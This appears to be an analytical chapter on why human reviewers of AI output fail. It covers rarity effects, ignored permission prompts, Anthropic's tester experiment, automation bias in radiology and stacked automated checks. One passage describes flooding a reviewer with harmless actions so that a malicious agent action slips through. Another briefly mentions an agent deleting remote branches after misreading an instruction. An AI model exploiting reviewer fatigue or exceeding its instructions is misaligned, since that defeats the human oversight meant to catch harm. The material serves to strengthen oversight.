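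*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there", while their sensitivity didn't reliably change. Professionals didn't reliably differ from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and data were unavailable for more than half of the eligible comparisons. Few of the studies used targets rarer than 1%, so they provide little evidence about dangers that occur once in a thousand actions.

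A change in criterion is partly a sensible response to rarity. Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how dangerous each action looks, and we put it on a scale. Harmless actions average 0, dangerous ones average 3, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. If a share $q$ of actions is dangerous, the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by objecting to everything that scores above

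$$1.5 + \frac{1}{3}\ln\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

This is 1.5 when half of the actions are dangerous and about 3.03 when 1% are. The table shows the results of each choice for 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous.

| Reviewer objects above | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions stopped | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 66 | 67 |
| 3.03 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 6.3 |

With the higher figure, the reviewer makes less than a tenth as many mistakes but misses half of the dangerous actions. That is a good trade if all mistakes are equally bad. But for the irreversible action in the earlier examples, where the loss is 100,000 for a bad action and 50 for stopping a good one, it raises the total loss from about 70,000 to 513,000. The reviewer can still tell good actions from bad ones as well as before, but is minimising the number of mistakes rather than the total loss.

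The shift can also happen without calculation. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe list other causes, including giving up the search too early and pressing the usual button out of habit. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most of the misses to drifting attention.

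Feedback makes the effect stronger. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted by nearly one standard deviation more when people were told after every trial whether they were right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which teaches people how rare the targets are. A developer who approves a command and sees nothing go wrong learns much the same thing. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and start to count borderline cases as targets.

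In bug reporting, valid reports may be the rare ones. At one point, fewer than 5% of the security reports curl received were real. If the rarity effect holds for written reports as it does for images, receiving many false reports takes up reviewers' time and also makes them more likely to reject the real bugs they read.

### Warnings that people stop reading

Rarity makes reviewers miss things they are looking for, whereas in alert overriding they have stopped looking. Hospital prescribing software, for example, warns a doctor when two drugs may interact. Suppose 95 of every 100 warnings don't matter for the patient (an invented figure). A doctor who reads each warning carefully will override 95, while one who has stopped reading them will override all 100, including the five that matter. These rates are so close that a hospital looking only at them can hardly tell the careful doctor from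 the careless one. A break won't help the careless doctor either, because most of the warnings will still be irrelevant afterwards.

The same problem arises with Claude Code, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them, though it acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

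The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well users review commands. If 10 of every 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 990 of them, or 99%, which is more than users approve now. A person who rejected 30 of the 1,000 at random would also have an approval rate of 97%, but would stop only 0.3 of the 10 dangerous ones on average. To tell these reviewers apart, we need to know which commands they rejected.

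Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests they are willing to push back when a question is worth their attention. Plans come up less often than permission requests, and developers usually have an opinion about how to do the job. But the comparison doesn't show that people read plans 13 times as carefully as permission requests. A plan can be unsatisfactory in many harmless ways, so bad plans are probably far more common than bad commands. Approving a good plan also doesn't make every later command safe. The agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction could have had a good plan.

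Users' settings are better evidence that they find the requests tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without asking. About 62% had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Some of these people were probably right to do so, since a mistake in a disposable test environment does very little harm, but human review can't stop bad actions once a user has switched off the requests.

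### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

To find out what people miss, Anthropic needed commands it knew were dangerous. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran if they did.

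The testers stopped the command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. (The reviewer in the earlier table who passes 86% of bad candidates is based on this result.) Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. From the figures that Anthropic gives, we can work out how far the two overlapped:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
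| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Having them check everything the classifier allowed would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Tiredness can't explain most of the failure, because testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, when they were fresh. Each tester saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of harmless ones, so rarity and a growing belief that the requests were pointless may both have contributed. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

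It also compares different people, because each tester got only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when the command would appear or how many testers were in the early and late groups. If careless testers clicked through more requests before the command appeared, some of the fall would be due to their carelessness rather than to how long they had been working.

With this many testers, the true rate for people like them is probably between 12% and 16%, but the rate may differ for developers at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which would make them less careful than a developer whose project is at risk. They also knew less about the project, so some commands would have been harder to judge. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people try harder. I expect many developers would do better than 13.6% on their own code, but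 they would have to do several times better to match the classifier.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so we can't tell whether they failed to recognise danger or were reluctant to object. It also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in this test, and a classifier can catch more dangerous commands by blocking more of everything. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study in the announcement that made automatic approval the default, where it also claimed that business customers who use the feature produce about 25% more pull requests.

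Data from real use support the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically approved ones. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems.

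### When more review makes a system less safe

An automated guard decides which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. Turan argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that a guard that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can be more dangerous than one that sends five, because by the three-hundredth harmless request the reviewer is approving everything, including the one bad action. A reviewer who gets only five requests reads them all.

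Turan's evidence for this comes from a simulation. His reviewer is perfect for the first $K$ reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. (He calls this capacity $C$, which here stands for the downstream cost.) After $\ell$ reviews, reliability is

$$\max\bigl(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02\max(0,\ \ell - K)\bigr).$$

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches the minimum after 65 reviews. The safest policy sends only some actions to the reviewer, because sending too few lets dangerous ones run without review and sending too many tires the reviewer. With a capacity of 10, the safest policy sends 64% of actions and lets 56% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 69% when the reviewer sees everything. With a capacity of 50, it sends 72% and lets 22% through, compared with 39%.

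An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, a guard that sends 88% of routine actions for review turns 50 harmless actions into 44 reviews, 19 over the reviewer's capacity, and the attack succeeds about 40% of the time. A guard that sends only 26% keeps the reviewer within capacity until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions. With 250, the attack succeeds about 80% of the time against this guard too.

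Anthropic's study partly supports the decline that Turan assumed, since its testers got worse after 50 requests. But they started at 17%, far from the perfect reliability of his fresh reviewer. Turan's model also doesn't let the reviewer take breaks and recover.

Anthropic's figures are enough for a rough calculation. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and a reviewer stops 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 they see and 5% after that. An automated filter picks out the 50 most suspicious actions, which include 7 of the dangerous ones. The reviewer then stops

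$$7 \times 0.17 \approx 1.2.$$

If the operator sends all 1,000 in the order they arrive, an average of 0.5 dangerous actions fall in the first 50 and 9.5 come later, so the reviewer stops

$$0.5 \times 0.17 + 9.5 \times 0.05 \approx 0.56.$$

Reviewing all 1,000 actions takes twenty times as much review as checking only the 50 the filter selects, but stops fewer than half as many dangerous actions. Much of this difference depends on which actions the filter selects. Fifty actions chosen at random would contain 0.5 dangerous ones on average, and the reviewer would stop fewer than 0.1. For filtering to stop more dangerous actions than reviewing everything, the filter's 50 must include at least 4 of the 10 dangerous ones.

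The order of review also affects how many dangerous actions a reviewer stops. A reviewer who could read all 1,000 actions, starting with the 50 most suspicious, would stop about 1.3 dangerous ones, slightly more than by reading the 50 alone. The extra reviews do harm only when they come before a dangerous action. Reviewers can leave bug reports until they have been sorted, but they usually can't do this with an agent's actions, because each one depends on the last. Turan's argument is therefore strongest for live approval requests and much weaker for a queue that reviewers can sort.

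None of these policies is safe. Even when the filter selects 50 actions, nearly nine of the 10 dangerous ones go ahead, three without review and almost six with a reviewer's approval. The real number might be somewhat lower, because 14% of the selected actions are dangerous instead of 1%, and people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common.

### Breaks, rotation, batching and planted items

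Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the vigilance decline. Klein and Feltmate describe another experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. Telling observers how they were doing also helped.

Rotating reviewers should help for the same reason, provided shifts are short. If half of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes, changing reviewers every two hours is much too late. In the example, 20 fresh reviewers who each read 50 of the 1,000 actions would stop 1.7 of the 10 dangerous ones, more than under any of the other policies. This assumes that every reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions when fresh, and rest cannot raise the rate above that. An operator with reviewers like Anthropic's testers would therefore let through more than eight dangerous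 actions even after paying for 20 people.

Rest does not prevent the misses caused by rarity, which have proved much harder to reduce. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one increased the detection of rare targets. This remedy inserted short bursts of common targets with feedback between longer periods of rare targets without feedback. People kept searching as if targets were still common. They also gave more false alarms, which is worth accepting for the irreversible action but probably not for unit tests. Some evidence suggests that a burst of practice helps airport screeners too.

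Batching can produce a similar effect with real candidates. If the operator presents the most suspicious ones together, the reviewer sees a batch in which 14% are dangerous instead of a stream in which 1% are. Asking about a whole plan is another kind of batching, and the 39% rejection rate makes it look promising. Both ideas are inferences from studies of other questions, and neither establishes how large a batch should be. A batch with a single button to approve everything could easily make review worse.

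Operators can also make bad candidates more common by planting fake ones. To raise the share of dangerous actions in the example from 1% to 10%, the operator would have to add 100 fakes, which is 10% more work for the reviewer. Raising it to 50%, as in the laboratory, would take 980 fakes and nearly double the work. The fakes should cover rare kinds of danger as well as common ones, since players of the airport game mostly missed the kinds they rarely saw. Approving a fake must not run anything, as in Anthropic's test.

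The evidence on planting is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people read each case. Planting could still be better than a single reader working alone, and it may be cheaper than paying for a second one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* presents planted trials as a way to reduce the effect, while describing it as stubborn. (Planted items can also measure how much reviewers miss, which is a separate use.)

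Feedback to reviewers may matter as much as the planted items. In a mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, people who got summaries exaggerating how much they had missed became so ready to report cancer that the rarity effect reversed. An operator shouldn't deceive its reviewers, but it can tell them about every planted item they approved and leave out their many correct approvals, since hearing about those mainly teaches reviewers to expect that there is nothing to find.

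The remedy for alert overriding is to send fewer useless warnings. A developer who has approved 500 harmless commands has correctly learned that such requests are usually harmless, and neither a rest nor a reminder will change that. Removing the requests that almost nobody needs to see makes the remaining ones worth reading, but some actions will then run without human review.

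## Automation bias in people who review AI output

A rested reviewer with a short queue can still approve a bad candidate because an automated system has already given an answer. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or lack of output, instead of checking other evidence. According to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in medical diagnosis, researchers first described it in aviation. Much of the recent evidence comes from doctors reading scans.

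### Wrong suggestions, silence and justified reliance

Automation bias leads to two errors:

- A reviewer accepts a wrong suggestion. For example, an AI marks a harmless shadow on a scan as a tumour, and the radiologist agrees.
- A reviewer misses something the system did not flag. For example, the AI marks nothing, and the radiologist overlooks a tumour they would have found alone.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separately tested how people respond to wrong advice and to missing advice, each at the first failure after a run of correct output. They call the response to missing advice "complacency", though many writers use "automation bias" for both. Both errors also occur in software development. For example, a developer may take an AI code reviewer's lack of comments as approval and merge a faulty patch.

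Fatigue is a different problem from automation bias because it can cause errors even when there is no machine suggestion to follow. The wartime radar observers had no machine advising them and still missed more blips as the watch went on. Automation bias can affect the first case of the day, before the reviewer is tired. The two are hard to separate in practice, and both may have affected Anthropic's testers.

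Relying on a system isn't a bias when the system is accurate enough to justify it. Suppose an AI classifies bug reports correctly 98% of the time and a reviewer working alone manages 90% (both figures are invented). The reviewer would make fewer mistakes by always following the AI. But the operator pays for the review to catch the 2% that the AI gets wrong, and a reviewer who always follows the AI catches none of them. Reliance is excessive when a proper check would have been worth the effort.

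Reviewers often can't tell how much they should rely on a system. Hundreds of US hospitals used a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that it missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so none of them could work out these error rates.

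To measure automation bias, researchers also need to know what people would have decided without the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts every answer that matches the AI's wrong answer as automation bias. Some trainees would have made the same mistake unaided, so this method can overstate the bias.

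### How attention produces it

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, proposed a single explanation for complacency and automation bias, which psychologists had usually studied separately. They reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated task for a person's attention. It makes sense to attend to the manual tasks, because they stop if nobody does them, while the automated task usually goes well by itself. The person then looks at less of the evidence that could contradict the system, and so has little reason to doubt a wrong answer.

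If this is right, reviewers will check a more reliable system less carefully, because checking it rarely turns up an error. A developer who approves an agent's commands while writing other code would also probably check them less well than one doing nothing else.

People also follow wrong suggestions in experiments where they have only one task, so competing tasks can't be the whole explanation. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for hospital safety staff that draws on the same paper, lists two further causes. People tend to choose the option that takes the least mental effort, and they often believe that a machine's analysis is better than their own.

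### What radiologists do when the AI is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The researchers had made up the system. For each mammogram, it suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

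| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when it was incorrect. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that made an image look more suspicious than it was.

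Every reading came with a suggestion, so we don't know how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have misjudged without one. Sánchez adds that the invented system was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that experts are susceptible to wrong advice, but we can't reliably estimate from it how much accuracy a real clinic loses.

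*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings made with and without AI, which Dratsch and colleagues did not do. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) on 20 brain scans, both with and without AI. The table covers the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

| Readers' experience | Rated "unremarkable" without AI | Rated "unremarkable" with AI |
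|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Here the most experienced readers were not swayed at all. One possible reason is that the AI marked a specific place, so an expert could look at the vessel and recognise a harmless variation, whereas a BI-RADS category doesn't show a radiologist where to look. But with only nine readers in total, the difference between the two studies could also be due to chance.

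Both experiments concern wrong suggestions. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of missing ones, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so the true size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, it is harder to guard against than a false alarm, because the screen shows no prompt for the reader to check.

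### When correcting an error takes work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked each of 2,784 people to check ten suggested figures for companies' carbon dioxide emissions against tables from the companies' reports. The participants thought the suggestions came from an AI, but the researchers controlled them. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, whether participants who flagged an error also had to correct it, and whether accurate work earned a bonus.

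People who had to supply the correction flagged fewer errors and accepted more wrong suggestions. They may have been saving effort, since agreeing took one step and disagreeing took two. Many review tools have the same imbalance. A developer can approve a pull request with one click, but usually has to write an explanation to reject it. An operator could make rejecting a candidate as easy as accepting it, and have someone else fix it.

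The bonus had no consistent effect. The strongest predictor of performance was the participant's attitude to AI, which Beck and colleagues had measured in a separate survey a week earlier. Sceptics found more of the errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation relied on it too much. But the study didn't assign these attitudes at random, so sceptics may just be more careful people, in which case making someone more sceptical wouldn't make them a better reviewer.

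### Doctors with wrong advice from a language model

Language models usually give their suggestions as fluent prose, which could make a wrong answer sound more certain than it is. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no direct test of it.

The closest randomised trial involved 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a language model whenever they wanted. The researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors, who reasoned less accurately than the others. The course did not prevent this effect, but because the trial had no group of untrained doctors, it is unknown whether the course reduced it.

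Sánchez also describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by about the same amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, and people who learn to distrust AI may still accept the same mistake from a colleague.

The results of experiments like these also depend on which labels are treated as correct. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) had 51 people classify medical images with and without AI. Scored against the images' original labels, their accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI. The gain was about half as large, from 78.4% to 80.8%, on 27 cases that were unambiguous under an independent standard set by radiologists. If an AI has learned from labels that contain errors, people who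 copy its errors will seem to have improved when scored against those labels.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The strongest evidence in favour of AI assistance comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening at four sites in southwest Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. The trial assigned 105,934 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system helped to decide how many radiologists were needed. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the AI procedure:

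1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but the marks stayed hidden until they had finished reading the images.
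4. For the riskiest 1%, radiologists had instructions to call the woman back for further tests unless the AI's finding was obviously false.

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which appear after a negative screening result and before the next round is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported this outcome after at least two years of follow-up. The table's interval cancer counts are calculated from the reported rates.

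| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

(Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared.)

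The AI procedure needed 44% fewer readings than the standard procedure and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. About 30% of the women called back had cancer, compared with 26% under the standard one. Pathologists confirmed the cancers from tissue samples, so the AI could not have influenced the diagnoses used to evaluate it.

The interval-cancer result is less decisive. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to count an increase of up to 20% as "non-inferior", and the result only just met that standard. The AI procedure was therefore probably not much worse on this measure, but the result doesn't prove that it was better.

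Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only about 11. The two groups were randomly assigned and almost the same size, so they should have had about the same number of cancers, yet the totals were 420 with AI and 355 without. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early could be valuable. Others may never have harmed the woman, in which case treating them did more harm than good. The trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, which suggests that many mattered.

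### How bias and benefit can coexist

MASAI compares the results of two whole procedures. It doesn't record how often a radiologist missed a cancer because the AI had given the examination a low score, so automation bias may have occurred in the trial but been outweighed by the AI's help.

Suppose an AI flags 900 of 1,000 cancers and misses the other 100. Without the AI, radiologists would find 74% of the cancers it flags and 71% of those it misses. With the AI, they would find 85% of the cancers it flags but 39% of those it misses. The 71% and 39% come from the eye-tracking study. The other figures are invented to give totals close to MASAI's.

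| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 900 cancers that the AI flags | 666 | 765 |
| 100 cancers that the AI misses | 71 | 39 |
| All 1,000 | 737 | 804 |

The radiologists find 67 more cancers in total, even though automation bias makes them miss 32 that they would have found alone. A trial that counts only the totals would correctly show a benefit, while an experiment limited to cancers the AI missed would correctly show that radiologists found little more than half as many of them as they would have alone. With these detection rates, if the AI misses more than about 26% of cancers, radiologists find fewer in total with it than without it.

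The error rate therefore explains much of the conflict between the trial and the laboratory. In Dratsch and colleagues' test set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. At that rate, their inexperienced readers would be right about 62% of the time overall. If only 2% of suggestions were wrong and the readers behaved the same way, they would be right about 79% of the time. But their behavior might change, because according to Parasuraman and Manzey, people check a more reliable system less.

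The people and the procedure also differed. Fourteen of MASAI's 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening images. Their decisions affected real patients, they read the images before seeing the AI's marks, and a second radiologist read the examinations most likely to show cancer. The trial doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

Other trials support the benefit of AI in screening but don't establish what causes it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, covers ScreenTrustCAD, which replaced one of two radiologists with an AI and found about as many cancers. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study with one radiologist per examination, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The review advises against using its pooled estimate because the three studies behind it asked different questions.

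A result like MASAI's may not carry over to bug reports or an agent's commands, because it depended on an AI that was right about most cancers and a task in which an expert could check a mark by looking at it. An operator therefore has to measure how reviewers perform with and without the AI, including on cases where the AI is wrong.

### Remedies for over-reliance

Reviewers who form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer have something to compare it with. MASAI did this only partly, since radiologists could see the risk scores but not the marks. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD did not see the AI's results when they read the images, and a case that the AI scored highly went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had selected it. Radiologists therefore could not defer to the AI during the first reading, though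 they could still do so in the discussion.

Neither trial compared judging first with seeing the AI's answer from the start, so they don't show how much judging first helps. It also takes as long as an unaided review, and it doesn't guarantee a careful one. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, people working without AI answered 18.8% of the images in under three seconds, although most of these were easy.

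AI can also comment on a judgement after a person has made it. At ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, paper reviewers received AI suggestions by email after submitting their reviews. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say that reviewers revised about a quarter of the reviews in a randomised trial of more than 20,000. Reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgement. The suggestions mostly asked them to be more specific, so we can't tell from the trial whether they would have resisted wrong advice about a paper's merits.

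For many candidates, the reviewer can't judge before the model does, because there is nothing to judge until the model proposes something. An operator can still hide part of the proposal at first. For example, a maintainer could rate a bug's severity before seeing the model's rating, or run the test before reading the model's explanation of why it fails.

Sánchez suggests that AI helped in screening partly because a radiologist can check a marked spot quickly, while checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this hypothesis, but it fits the advice to send a reproducible crash with a bug report. Reviewers must also know how to interpret the evidence they are shown. In the aneurysm study, inexperienced readers could look at the marked vessel too, but still followed false alarms.

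An explanation is useful if it leads the reviewer to evidence, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Many methods for explaining an AI's output produce an approximation after the fact instead of describing the actual computation. Sánchez notes that two such methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which misleading explanations harmed people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct. When a model writes 4,000 words in support of a bug report, the reviewer has more to read but may not have any more evidence to check.

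**Warnings and training.** *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, describes a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Together with the trial of doctors who had taken the AI course, this suggests that general knowledge about AI errors isn't enough to stop reviewers from accepting them, since a reviewer who knows that 5% of suggestions are wrong still doesn't know which ones.

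Practice on the system's actual mistakes might work better. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. An operator could therefore include some known mistakes in a reviewer's first few cases. But this could make reviewers reject good suggestions, because people tend to lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it fail, even when it outperforms them.

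**Accountability.** Dratsch told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that it can help if users feel responsible for their own decisions. He also suggested showing the probability of each output and teaching users how the system reasons. His experiment did not test these proposals. In *Bias in the Loop*, a bonus for accuracy failed, which is a reason to doubt that accountability would help, though paying people for accuracy is different from making them answer for a mistake.

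One form of accountability is to record a reason for each decision. Sánchez cites an opinion article that advises doctors to be able to justify accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendation without relying on the recommendation itself. An operator that adopts this rule should apply it to acceptances as well as rejections. If only rejections need a written reason, rejecting takes extra work, and the same extra work made people accept more errors in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

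Two reviewers who have seen the same wrong suggestion may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Beck and colleagues point out that studies often measure the quality of AI-assisted labels by how well the annotators agree, which can make the labels look better than they are. A second reviewer is more useful if they don't see the AI's answer.

### When people reject good suggestions

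People can also trust a system too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls this "algorithmic aversion". At a review gate, this distrust causes false negatives because the reviewer rejects good candidates.

In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, fifty doctors worked through complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, an early and now outdated language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors gained little from advice that was usually better than their own answers. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they may also have asked the model poor questions. The trial did not test either explanation.

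Remedies for over-reliance are harder to judge because they may cause aversion. In an invented example, a reviewer passes 95% of good candidates and 40% of bad ones. After a stern warning about AI errors, they pass 75% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones. They have become stricter, but the gap between the two rates is still 55 points, so they are no better at telling good candidates from bad.

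Whether the warning was worthwhile depends on the application. For the unit test from the earlier examples, which has an even chance of being good, the warning reduces the average value of a review from 10 to 8. For the irreversible action, which has a 99.9% chance of being right, it raises the average value from about −2.5 to 7.5. A study of a remedy therefore needs to report both how many correct suggestions people rejected and how many AI errors they caught.

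### Loss of skill

A reviewer who relies on an AI may get worse at working without it. The only direct evidence Sánchez found comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI that points out possible growths on the video. Researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

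The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors, and the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. But the centres did not randomly assign patients to be examined with or without AI. If doctors used AI on patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer. Seasonal or other changes over the six months could also have contributed. Sánchez treats the result as an early warning sign, and it does not show whether the decline lasts.

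Even a real decline might reflect reduced attention rather than lost skill, because doctors may have become used to waiting for a prompt and paid less attention when the AI was unavailable. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people who had worked with an AI were less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone. A reviewer who is out of the habit of looking may recover quickly, while one who has forgotten what to look for needs retraining, and trainees who have always had an AI may never have learned what to look for.

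In randomised trials, the same kind of AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by about 9 to 14 percentage points. A hospital that uses it for every examination could therefore still find adenomas in more examinations than before, as long as the AI works. The loss of unaided skill matters more to an operator who keeps a human reviewer to catch the AI's mistakes, because the reviewer has to catch those without its help. Giving reviewers a regular share of cases without AI would let them practise and let the operator measure whether their unaided accuracy is falling. Sánchez proposes such audits but notes that nobody has yet shown that they make patients safer.

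## Automated checks before the human reviewer

An operator whose reviewers are overloaded, tired or too inclined to agree can have software check the candidates first. Meta's automated assessors, for example, cut human review by about 70%. An automated check has its own false positives and false negatives, and its value depends heavily on whether it makes the same mistakes as the other stages of review.

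### Two gates in a row

In an invented example, a model produces 1,000 bug reports, 100 of them real. An automated check passes 90% of the real reports and 20% of the false ones, which leaves 270 for a person to read, 90 of them real. The operator then adds a second automated check with the same error rates.

If the two gates' errors are independent, together they pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the real reports and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the others, so the reviewer reads 117 reports. If their errors are identical, the second gate passes everything the first one passed, and the reviewer still reads 270.

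| | Real reports passed | Bad reports passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gate | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Two gates, independent mistakes | 81 | 36 | 69% |
| Two gates, fully shared mistakes | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Two gates, shared mistakes on bad reports only | 81 | 180 | 31% |

The setup in the last row is worse than a single gate. Both gates pass the same bad reports but reject different real ones, so the second gate's only effect is to reject more real bugs.

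Most real pairs of gates fall somewhere in between. If each gate passes a share $a$ of bad candidates, and the correlation between their mistakes is $\rho$, the pair passes

$$a^2 + \rho\,a(1-a).$$

If the mistakes of the two gates in the example had a correlation of 0.56, the gates would pass 13% of the bad reports, or 117. The second gate would remove 63 bad reports, compared with 144 if the mistakes were independent.

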